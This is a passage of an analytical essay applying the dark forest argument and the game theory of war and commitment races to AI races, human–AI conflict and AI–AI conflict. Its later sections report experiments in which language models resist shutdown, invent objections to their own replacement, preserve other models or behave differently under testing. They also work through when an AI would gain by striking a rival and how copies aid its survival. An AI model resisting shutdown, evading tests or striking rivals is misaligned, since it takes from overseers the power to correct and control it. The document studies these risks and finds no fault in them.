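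Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow it down. Ignoring repeated warnings would also reveal its hostile intentions and give others grounds for harsher measures. That would increase *L*, but the harshest measures could start the war the plan is supposed to prevent. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they think either might take the risk if the other's AIs were clearly improving themselves rapidly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

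Wildeford and Delaney's critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, raised the problems of identifying an attacker and retaliating reliably. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage delays a project whether or not anyone knows who did it, so neither identification nor retaliation is necessary. This is true of the delay itself, but a victim that doesn't know who attacked it can't tell what it must do to stop the attacks, and might blame the wrong country. If the sabotage looked like an ordinary technical failure, as in A. Nobody's silent war, it would deter no one.

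### Should data centers be easy to attack?

Sabotage can deter a race only if it is likely to work. From this, Delaney concludes that people who favor the plan should want data centers to be in remote places and not to have the strongest possible cybersecurity. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals might see as a serious escalation.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two analysts at RAND, recommend nearly the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that rivals have less reason to launch one. They model this on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also favors resilience, combined with mutual restraint and assurances,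 as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

Ou uses *q* for the chance that a strike succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep it high, while Frelinger and Mueller want to lower it. If sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping a project, few states will start one, but any state that panics has a tempting target. If the chance is only 20 percent, panic is less likely to lead to an attack, but the race goes on. Resilience is therefore the better choice if war is the greater danger, and vulnerability is better if the greater danger is that superintelligence will escape human control.

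Countries with weak AI programs complicate either approach. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others because it can't compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a state might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. By removing that hope, resilience could restrain China but push Russia toward war.

### Rivals who need each other

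Cai Cuihong (2025), in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the Thucydides Trap?"), argues that China and the United States are less likely to go to war because they depend on each other. The trap is the idea that a rising power and the ruling power it threatens tend to go to war. Cai, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, calls the alternative "symbiotic rivalry", in which the two countries compete fiercely within a system that neither can break without seriously harming itself.

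Cai sees three ties between the United States and China. The first is an economic supply chain: the United States leads in chip design, the Netherlands makes the most advanced manufacturing equipment, South Korea and Taiwan make the chips, and mainland China refines rare earths and is a huge market for the finished products. A country that breaks this chain also damages its own industry. Second, the two countries share dangers that neither can deal with alone, such as AI-driven cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Third, their researchers use the same open software, read each other's papers and meet at the same conferences, so each side has a more realistic idea of what the other can do.

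Cai acknowledges that AI also increases fear. It can shift power within a few years instead of decades, and civilian advances quickly become military ones. Nobody can count an AI model's capabilities the way each side could count the other's warheads during the Cold War. Washington worries about losing its lead, and Beijing worries that export controls will lock it out permanently. Cai even says that AI makes holding back from an attack riskier, because a cyberattack could cripple a country's command systems before it could respond.

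Ou's strike threshold helps to weigh the economic ties against the fears. The formula counts damage to the attacker's own economy as part of *K*, the cost of striking. Suppose strikes succeed 70 percent of the time and attacking would do the attacker a tenth as much harm as its own destruction. Striking is then worthwhile only if the chance of being attacked exceeds 44 percent, compared with 30 percent if attacking did the attacker no harm. But economic ties matter only to a government that weighs wealth against survival. A government that really followed Liu's first axiom would ignore them, as would one convinced that its rival was about to become unbeatable.

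The ties are also unequal. Cai cites a US Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14 percent. The United States and its allies control more than 90 percent of the supply of equipment for making advanced chips. Washington has used this advantage to restrict what China can buy, and China has responded by developing its own chips, which makes Washington more anxious. Cai also advises China to depend less on foreign technology. That may be sensible for China, but it would weaken the economic restraint the argument relies on.

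### What the two governments have done

The behavior of the United States and China so far fits Cai's mixture of rivalry and dependence better than it fits Liu's forest. In 2023 both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. American politicians do talk about a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as writing, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports, and has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to allow this if it expected China to use AI to destroy the United States.

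Rendall and colleagues also see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organizations linked to the United States are almost entirely responsible for the claim that China is racing. Some of them work for technology companies that would benefit from looser regulation. The lack of public signs is limited evidence, because a country racing in secret might show just as few. Still, leading Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, which would be odd if China were trying to hide its progress.

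China also leads the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined in July 2026. The July essay describes the group as a deliberate counterweight to the West. But starting a public organization is the opposite of what Luo Ji's hunters do, since they try to stay hidden.

Restraint could still collapse if either side believed it was losing a race. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could make China feel it has to join one. Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

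Whether a government races to superintelligence or pauses may depend on how bad it thinks losing would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this choice for two states. One possible outcome is a "safe loss", in which a state's rival wins but the state remains safe. Suppose winning is worth 100, a safe loss 40 and a catastrophe nothing. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If only one races, it can take more care, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 20 percent. For a state whose rival is racing, racing is worth 28 and pausing 32, so it should pause even though it cannot win that way. But if a safe loss is worth only 10, racing is worth 22 and pausing 8, so it should race.

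A safe loss is worth little to a government that expects the winner to destroy it. Foreign governments may fear that the United States would use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their countries' survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling." With these payoffs, China would rather lose safely than race if it valued a safe loss at more than about 33, so a believable American promise not to trample it could slow the race without threatening sabotage. Such a promise is hard to make believable because normal international pressure would no longer restrain a country with that much power. Delaney suggests that the United States could require its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without the same rule, but doubts that Washington would accept such tight constraints.

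## How does it differ from commitment races and other explanations of conflict?

Political scientists say there is a commitment problem when two sides can't settle a dispute because one of them could later break its promise. This can start a war even between sides that understand each other's intentions perfectly. The dark forest argument relies partly on this problem, since a technological explosion would let a neighbor break any promise. It also relies on mutual fear, which strategists studied long before Liu. It has less in common with explanations of conflict based on bluffing about one's strength or on commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves to threats. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and some of the remedies conflict.

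### Fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether an armed householder and burglar could heighten each other's fears if both calculated instead of panicking. He first gave each step in the chain of fears its own probability, but these probabilities were unrelated, so a player would have to guess each one separately.

In the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling starts instead from a basic chance, *P*, known to both players, that each will attack when he shouldn't, through irrationality, error or a secret taste for war. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If *P* is 20 percent for both players, choosing peace is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so both choose peace. If it is 80 percent, peace is worth 0.04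 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

The limit in this example is 50 percent. Below it, fear adds nothing to the basic danger, and above it war is certain. War follows even if only one player is over the limit, because the other then attacks in self-defense and the first, foreseeing this, attacks too. Ou's corrected chain of suspicion behaves the same way when all civilizations are alike, so about half a century before Liu published Luo Ji's regress, Schelling had found where it stops.

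Schelling did find that fear can build on itself when people act out of nervousness. If fright makes each of two armed men a little more likely to shoot, and each can see the other's fright, both may grow more frightened until one fires. The formula that Ou withdrew describes players who are nervous in this way.

Schelling's remedy is for each side to make surprise attacks harder, including its own. He compares the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. A country may likewise gain by improving its enemy's warning system. Suppose winning a war is worth 1.5 to each side, more than peace, but a surprise attack succeeds only with probability *Q* and otherwise gains nothing. Peace is then stable if the basic danger, *P*, is below 1 − 1.5*Q*. When *Q* is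 60 percent, peace can survive a basic danger of up to 10 percent, and when *Q* is 40 percent, up to 40 percent. Liu's hunters do the opposite by hiding, which preserves each one's ability to surprise the others and gives them more reason to fear it.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that two states would go to war from mutual fear alone. If both would rather wait, they only need to coordinate, which they can do by talking. Liu's civilizations can't talk in time, so mutual fear explains war between them better than it explains war between states.

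### Bluffing about strength

Fearon asks why states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 in the fighting, whoever wins. Any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war. The same puzzle applies to the civilizations in Liu's dark forest. A civilization facing destruction would give up almost anything to survive, and its attacker might gain more from learning what it knows than from destroying it.

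One of Fearon's answers is that each side has private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and may gain by misstating it. Suppose A knows that war would cost B either 0.1 or 0.4, and thinks the two equally likely. B would give up 0.6 of the territory in either case, but 0.9 only if its cost is high. A can get 0.6 for certain by demanding that much, while demanding 0.9 gets it 0.9 half the time and a war worth 0.4 to A the other half, an average of 0.65. A therefore demands 0.9 and accepts an even chance of war.

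It wouldn't help to ask B how much a war would hurt it, because B would say it was ready to fight either way. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and discounted the warning. Actions such as mobilizing troops are more convincing, but only because they make war more likely, and a state that meant to back down would be less willing to take that risk.

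States may also hide their strength. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese knew much more about both armies. Explaining how they planned to win might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but it would also have spoiled the plan.

In the chain of suspicion, Luo Ji's civilizations don't know whether a stranger is dangerous, whereas Fearon's states know that they have a dispute but not how hard the other side would fight over it. States therefore often try to look more dangerous than they are, which would draw an attack on a civilization in Liu's dark forest.

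Better information doesn't always bring peace, either. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and became readier to fight as it found out. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Similarly, after several years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's strength but keep fighting.

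### When power is about to shift

In Fearon's other main explanation, war can occur even when both sides are fully informed. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A would win a war with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second. A war would reduce each side's total payoff by 0.1, and the winner would keep the prize from then on.

| | A gets | B gets |
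|---|---|---|
| War now | 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 | 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Peace, with B as generous as possible now | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| A binding agreement | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The most B can offer now is the whole first prize. In the second period A could secure only 0.2 by fighting (0.3 − 0.1), so B has no reason to give it more. A therefore attacks now, although both sides know everything and would prefer a peaceful split of 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B. That split requires B to hand over 0.4 of the second prize, and A knows that B will offer only 0.2 when the time comes.

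If something obliged B to leave A slightly more than 0.3 in the second period, A would not go to war. B could also prevent war by limiting its own growth so that A's later chance of winning stayed above 0.4. Fearon notes that European powers once did something similar when they made gains and let their rivals take territory as compensation.

Making war more destructive reduces what A gains by attacking now, but it also weakens A's threat to fight later, which is B's only reason to share the second prize. A may therefore still do better by attacking. If each side lost 0.3 in a war, attacking now would bring A 1.1, while waiting would bring it only 1 because it could secure none of the second prize.

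The result also assumes that B can dictate the terms in the second period. If A could bargain for everything the two sides save by avoiding a later war, it would get 0.4 then and have no reason to attack. Powell gives a condition under which war breaks out however the sides bargain. Let *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> be what the rising side can secure by fighting now and by fighting in the next period, and let *S* be what the two sides together save by not fighting now. Leaving out any discount for delay, war is unavoidable if

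*M*<sub>2</sub> − *M*<sub>1</sub> > *S*

In the example, B can secure 0.5 now and 0.6 later. This gain of 0.1 is less than the 0.2 that peace saves, so war is avoidable if B doesn't press its full advantage. But if A's chance of winning fell to 0.1, B could secure 0.8 later, a gain of 0.3, and would have no reason to keep any promise generous enough to satisfy A.

In Powell's longer version of the game, war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize the sides are fighting over. If the sides care enough about the future, the declining side attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to jump by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). That threshold is about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the prize, but no jump is large enough if war destroys half of it.

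The theory of war supports Luo Ji's case for a preventive strike better than the rest of his argument, because a technological explosion would be a very large and fast shift in power. But Fearon's declining state attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, not because it expects its rival to attack, so a guaranteed share of what is in dispute would satisfy it. A civilization that cares only about survival would need a guarantee that its neighbor won't destroy it, and the neighbor might soon be too strong for anyone to enforce that guarantee.

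Powell finds that the same mechanism can produce preemptive strikes, because a side that stops to bargain gives the other a chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the other side. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, although both prefer peace to a gunfight. Suppose whichever side attacks first wins 60 percent of the time, and each side loses the equivalent of 5 percent of what they are disputing if they fight. Neither will hold back for less than 55 percent, and they can't both have that much. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the other. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this extreme, since even the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons.

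*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's explanations for war to the approach of superintelligence and treats commitment problems as the greater danger. Mutual assured AI malfunction is a response to the same problem.

Powell describes another reason for war, which is that guarding against a threat forever may use up more resources than fighting once to remove it. This can hold without ignorance or a shift in power. A civilization that expected to hide from a neighbor for millions of years might reason the same way.

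### War between people and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses this theory to ask whether people and AI would fight. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Much weaker AIs would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with us, just as people don't bargain with ants. The AIs wouldn't need their own government, because they could fight a civil war inside human states.

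Goldstein expects people and AI to disagree about who would win. Scores on tests of AI ability don't translate into odds of victory, there would be no earlier war to learn from, and people can't read an AI's plans from its inner workings. Many people may also feel certain of victory because they think of AI as a tool. By Fearon's definitions, this last mistake is poor reasoning rather than private information, so people might still not believe an AI that honestly revealed its strength.

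Power would also shift toward AIs, which improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may eventually improve themselves. With people as A and the AI as B in the two-period example, people have a reason to fight now even if they know the AI would prefer peace.

Goldstein adds that some compromises would themselves shift power. An AI with permission to improve itself would become stronger, and one that accepted an off switch would become weaker. Fearon describes a similar dispute in 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement. In Powell's analysis, however, rational sides can keep adjusting the terms without fighting when each concession shifts power only slightly. An agreement that allowed small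 improvements and required new talks after each one would therefore be safer than a single large concession, as long as no small improvement led to a sudden jump in ability.

Even if war began, both sides might want to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side should limit itself only if the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human armies coordinate on obvious limits, such as borders, rivers or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Schelling called such limits focal points. But AIs may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for AIs sparing theirs, and AI data centers may stand inside human cities.

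Goldstein proposes measuring AI's abilities better, capping its growth, trading with it, and giving it political rights or even a territory such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a published "price list", which might match each human city to a cluster of computers. Capping AI's growth would address the shift in power directly. Rights, wealth and territory would give AI more to lose from war but also make it stronger, so granting them quickly could cause the shift Goldstein fears.

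### Racing to commit

Fearon and Powell describe wars that happen because nobody can make the binding promise that would keep the peace. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) is about agents that can bind themselves and do so too early. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent severe conflict involving AI, lists the piece among its research.

Kokotajlo illustrates the problem with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. In the payoffs below, A's comes first:

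| | B yields | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A commits** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If A knows that B has committed, A does better by yielding, which gets it 1, than by crashing, which gets it nothing. B therefore gains by committing before A does. Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected results, regardless of how the situation arose. Such agents are "bullies", because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to threats they believe.

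Learning about the other side can be a disadvantage. If A investigates and finds that B has committed, A yields and gets 1. If A commits without looking and B then finds out, A gets 5. Committing blindly is better for A if A thinks the chance that B has committed is below two thirds. B can reason the same way, and if both commit blindly, they crash. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits two thirds of the time and they crash 44 percent of the time. Each gets 1.67 on average, little more than half of what each would get if both yielded.

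According to *The Commitment Races problem*, the race depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it decides, not on which decides first by the clock. An AI might bind itself against rivals it had never met if it expected them to read its code or predict its behavior before making their own choices.

An AI could cause a disaster this way even if it only wanted to protect itself from bullying. Suppose two AIs are dividing gains, and each could get up to 10. The first can have 5 without reducing the second's share, but every unit beyond that takes two from the second. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two shares, gives them 5 and 10. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, gives them 6.67 each. Both are respectable definitions of fairness. If the first AI has bound itself to punish anyone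 who offers it less than 6.67, and the second to punish anyone who offers it less than 10, they will fight when they meet because each thinks the other is bullying it.

One objection is that an intelligent AI would foresee this danger. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit starts early, before the AI is wise enough to choose its commitments well. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats, but people can't easily bind themselves to a threat, while an AI might only have to change its code. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she had no way to commit herself to it. AIs might also be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about their reputation if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is serious, but thinks solving it could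 matter even more than giving AI the right values.

### Can agents avoid the race?

One proposed remedy for commitment races is to refuse unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose two people must agree how to divide $10 or get nothing, and the first demands $6. If the second thinks $5 is fair, she can accept with a probability just under five sixths, so that the demand earns the first person slightly less than $5 on average. The first person then gains nothing by committing to $6 early, and a small disagreement about fairness creates only a small chance of conflict.

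This deters only people who adjust their demands to her policy. Someone already bound to demand $6 will still demand it, and her refusals then lower his average from $6 to $5 and hers from $4 to $3.33. He may also sincerely think $6 is fair and be applying the same policy to her. The policy reduces the losses from disagreement but doesn't settle whose idea of fairness should prevail.

A firmer policy is to ignore threats altogether. The philosopher Derek Parfit described its risks in 1984 with a story about two people on an island. One has a bomb and enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave makes himself into someone who visibly ignores threats, which leaves his master with no reason to make any. But one day the master forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational for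 the slave to become someone who ignores threats, even though it was irrational to ignore the threat that killed him.

An agent could also refuse to find out what others have committed to. If nobody looks, nobody gains by making an irrevocable commitment. But an agent that wrongly expects its rival to look may still commit, and the two will end up in conflict. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an AI should avoid simulating its rival until it has made its own commitment. A few days later the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from leading to disaster.

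In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on remedies called safe Pareto improvements. These leave every side at least as well off as it would have been, however the original bargaining would have gone, and don't require agents to agree about what is fair. For example, two AIs might agree to replace war with a limited contest if both commit to incompatible demands.

Suppose that in the game of chicken each AI gets 0.9 from the contest, instead of nothing from war. If the AIs go on committing two thirds of the time, their average payoff rises from 1.67 to 2.07. But a milder contest also makes committing more tempting. In the new equilibrium each AI commits 95 percent of the time, and the average falls to 1.10, below the 1.67 they would have got without the agreement. The AIs therefore have to bargain as if the original war were still at stake, and adopt this rule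 before making commitments that conflict with it. If they do, people could let more capable AIs choose the bargaining strategy, with less risk that a mistake would be catastrophic.

### Where the dark forest differs

Liu's plot contains a game of chicken as well as a dark forest. A civilization must reveal nothing to hide from unknown hunters, but Luo Ji has to make his threat plain to the Trisolarans to deter them. They attack when Cheng Xin takes over from him because they expect her to back down. A threat works only if its target sees or predicts it, so an agent that is completely hidden from others can't use a commitment to influence them.

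If agents could verify each other's intentions, the chain of suspicion would end, but a commitment race would not, because agents that wish each other no harm may still want different shares of the same thing. The race might even intensify, because agents could not bluff and would immediately believe any real commitment, which would give each of them more reason to commit first. Agents with transparent minds, like the Trisolarans, would be well suited to such a race.

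The power to make binding promises similarly helps with one problem and can worsen another. It would prevent the war in the two-period example, because B could guarantee A 0.4 of the second prize. But it also lets an agent bind itself to a threat. An institution that enforced only agreements both sides had accepted would make promises like B's binding without doing the same for threats, though AIs able to rewrite their own code might not need an institution to bind themselves.

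A hunter destroys its target on purpose, because it expects to be safer afterwards. In a commitment race, neither agent wants to carry out its threat, since doing so brings a payoff of 0 when yielding would bring 1. They carry it out anyway because both have given up the ability to change their minds. Both would therefore welcome a milder substitute for war, as long as it didn't weaken their bargaining position. A hunter would accept a substitute only if it removed the danger as surely as a strike.

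| | What it assumes | What each side knows | What could prevent it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark forest argument | Survival comes first, a weak neighbor may suddenly become strong, and strikes often work | Not whether the other is or will remain peaceful | Verified intentions and limits on growth, less reliable weapons, or witnesses who punish attackers | Civilizations hide and destroy those they find |
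| Fear of surprise attack (Schelling) | Both prefer peace, but attacking is better than being caught by surprise | How likely the other is to attack without good reason | Making surprise harder for both sides | Both keep the peace, or both attack |
| Private information (Fearon) | The sides have a dispute, and each may gain by misstating its strength or resolve | Its own strength and resolve, but not the other's | Signals that a bluffer would not risk sending | Usually a bargain, sometimes a war |
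| Shifting power (Fearon, Powell) | One side will soon be much stronger, and nobody can enforce a promise | Everything relevant, including the other's motives | Slower growth, or a guaranteed share for the declining side | The declining side starts a preventive war |
| Commitment race (Kokotajlo) | Agents can bind themselves, and tend to give in to threats they believe | Often too little about the other's commitments when making its own | Policies that make unfair demands unprofitable, or a safe substitute for war | One side yields, or both carry out their threats |

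## Which of its premises hold for AI?

Liu's premise that distance isolates civilizations does not hold on Earth, where rivals can answer each other within seconds. His other premises are harder to dismiss. People can inspect an AI in ways they could never inspect an alien, but not reliably, and AI could plausibly bring about a technological explosion. Whether striking first is safer than waiting depends largely on how often an attack on a powerful AI would succeed, which nobody knows.

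The table gives rough answers for the survival axiom, the ability to hide, and the five conditions that *Dark Forest Theory* adds to Liu's axioms:

| Premise | AI against AI | AI against humanity | State against state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival comes first | Doubtful, since an AI can have copies | Truer of people than of AI | Partly, since governments accept some risk |
| Nobody enforces agreements | False while people control both AIs | Mostly true, since people are a party to the dispute | Mostly true |
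| Nobody can verify intentions | Partly false, if each allows inspection | Partly false of AI, which people can test | Mostly true of plans, less so of equipment |
| Answers come too late | False, unless one expects to win soon | The same | The same |
| A weak side may leap ahead | Possible | Most plausible here | Possible |
| Each side can hide | Models can, large data centers can't | AI might, people can't | Secret models, visible data centers |
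| Strikes often succeed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Does an AI put survival first?

In some experiments, a language model working on a task discovers that a mechanism is about to shut it down. Some models interfere with the mechanism while trying to finish the task, according to an overview in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that resistance reached 97 percent in one set of tests, despite instructions not to interfere.

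Other tests concern replacement. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model decides whether to approve a software upgrade, once as the program in use and once as the proposed replacement. The model counts as biased if it invents drawbacks of switching in the first role and dismisses equivalent drawbacks in the second. Ordinary caution about upgrades wouldn't explain that difference.

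These results don't establish that any model ranks survival above everything else. A model that disables an off switch to finish a task may be pursuing only the task. Experimenters could check this by telling it that another model will finish the work, which would remove most of its reason to resist if the task is its only goal. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* also mentions a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues of models that act to preserve another model. This behavior doesn't follow from Liu's axiom, and it could matter a great deal to people who thought they were in conflict with only one AI.

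An AI with almost any long-term aim has some reason to survive, because it can't pursue the aim once it is destroyed. If that is its only reason, its survival is worth only what it would add toward the aim. Suppose an AI loses 100 if it is destroyed and nobody else pursues its aim, loses 5 by launching a strike, and succeeds in 70 percent of strikes. By Ou's formula, it should strike if it thinks its rival is more than 37 percent likely to attack. If the rival would achieve 60 percent of the aim after destroying it, the AI loses only 40 by being destroyed, and the threshold rises to 48 percent.

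Copies weaken the premise further. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a portable disk. Suppose two AIs each keep copies in separate places, and a strike on any one copy succeeds 70 percent of the time. An attacker would destroy every copy 49 percent of the time if there were two, and 34 percent of the time if there were three. With a base threat of 10 percent, striking is the safer choice only if it succeeds more than 45 percent of the time, so a third copy makes waiting safer. This assumes the copies fail independently, but a single flaw in their shared code might disable all of them.

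It is unclear what counts as survival for such an AI. A copy restored from a month-old backup has lost a month of memories, and a retrained version may have different aims. If a faithful copy existed elsewhere, an AI that cared only about its aims might fear retraining more than deletion.

The survival axiom fits humanity better than it fits AI, because humanity has no backup. States fall in between. A government can survive the loss of an AI project, although it may believe that losing the AI race would eventually destroy it.

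### Who could punish an attack?

Liu's forest has no police, but AIs run on computers that people own, in countries with laws. If one company's AI attacked another's, the owners could cut its power or retrain it, and a court could punish the company. Under Ou's rule for enforcers, people who caught and shut down 60 percent of attacking AIs would keep the peace if at most 77 percent of strikes succeeded. If 95 percent succeeded, they would have to catch 90 percent of attackers.

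This works only while people control both AIs and notice what the AIs are doing, and it also depends on who owns them. No court has reliable power over both the American and Chinese governments, so an American AI and a Chinese one could be in much the same anarchy as those governments.

Humanity would have to enforce any agreement between itself and AI. Human law restrains an AI but gives it little protection. If a company promised never to delete an AI's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and then broke its promise, the AI could not take the company to court. An AI that expected this would have less reason to accept any bargain that made it easier to switch off. Goldstein proposes legal rights for AI, which might help, but a court would protect an AI only if people obeyed the court's rulings even when they were frightened.

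### Can anyone read an AI's intentions?

Developers can examine an AI's weights, read the reasoning it writes down, and run it thousands of times in invented situations. Nobody could do this to an alien civilization. Being able to inspect and test an AI is a stronger reason for trust than Zhang Xiaoyu's argument that AI is not alien because it learns from human writing, since an AI could understand people perfectly and still be hostile.

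Even an imperfect inspection provides some evidence if hostile AIs fail it more often than peaceful ones. Suppose 10 percent of AIs are hostile, and a test passes 95 percent of peaceful AIs and 30 percent of hostile ones. An AI that passes is then only 3.4 percent likely to be hostile. If strikes succeed 95 percent of the time, peace is impossible when the base threat is above 5 percent, so this test would make peace possible between two AIs that passed.

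The same test could also start a war. An AI that fails it is 61 percent likely to be hostile and 39 percent likely to be peaceful. Those odds are more than enough to justify a strike, even one with a 70 percent chance of success.

Tests become useless if hostile AIs learn to pass them as often as peaceful ones. If a model never attacks in 1,000 trials, experimenters can be 95 percent confident that it would attack in fewer than 0.3 percent of similar situations. But a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

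An AI that opened its weights to reassure a rival would also show the rival how to attack it. In Ou's terms, inspection could lower the base threat but raise the chance that a strike succeeds. A trusted inspector who examined both AIs and published only the verdict could avoid this. Governments have a similar problem with their laboratories, and they can't learn what a rival's leaders will decide next year by inspecting a data center. An AI also can't run thousands of copies of a human government to see what it would do.

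### How long does an answer take?

Two parties that deal with each other repeatedly can keep the peace by threatening to retaliate. *Dark Forest Theory* gives a limit on how long retaliation can take. Let *w* be the payoff per round of mutual restraint, *g* the payoff of striking a partner that holds back, and *p* the payoff when both strike. Let *r* now be the yearly rate at which a party discounts the future, and *τ* the round-trip delay in years. Restraint is worthwhile if

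*rτ* ≤ ln((*g* − *p*)/(*g* − *w*))

If *w* is 3, *g* is 5 and *p* is 1, the right-hand side is ln 2, or about 0.69. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the longest tolerable delay is about 23 years. Since signals have to travel both ways, only civilizations within about 11.5 light years of each other could cooperate on these terms. This includes Earth and Trisolaris, which are about four light years apart.

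The delay that matters on Earth is the time a victim needs to notice an attack and identify the attacker. A careful saboteur might go undetected for months, but that is far less than 23 years.

The formula assumes that the victim survives to strike back in every later round. If a strike instead destroys the victim 70 percent of the time, and a striker left alone gets 3 a round, the same as in peace, the limit on the delay falls to a little under 9 years. The limit stays above one year until strikes succeed about 97 percent of the time. If strikes always succeed, no delay is short enough. Quick communication therefore keeps the peace in this way only if the victim has a reasonable chance of surviving.

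Impatience is a more serious problem. If both sides think there is an even chance each year that one of them will win the race, they have much less future to protect. In the original example, the limit falls from 23 years to just under one year. If strikes also destroy the victim 70 percent of the time, the limit falls to a little over four months, and a covert attack might well go unexplained for that long. An AI that expected its makers to replace it soon would have the same reason to disregard the future, unless it cared about what happened after it was gone.

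### Could a rival leap ahead?

The gaps between leading AI models are currently small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, whose weights are private. For each open model, Raschka counted back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

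The lag depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at 4 months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Scores on public tests may therefore make the followers look closer than they are.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. This is a useful advantage, but hardly the technological explosion in Liu's argument. Open models have also been improving faster, with task length doubling every 3.9 months, and would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued.

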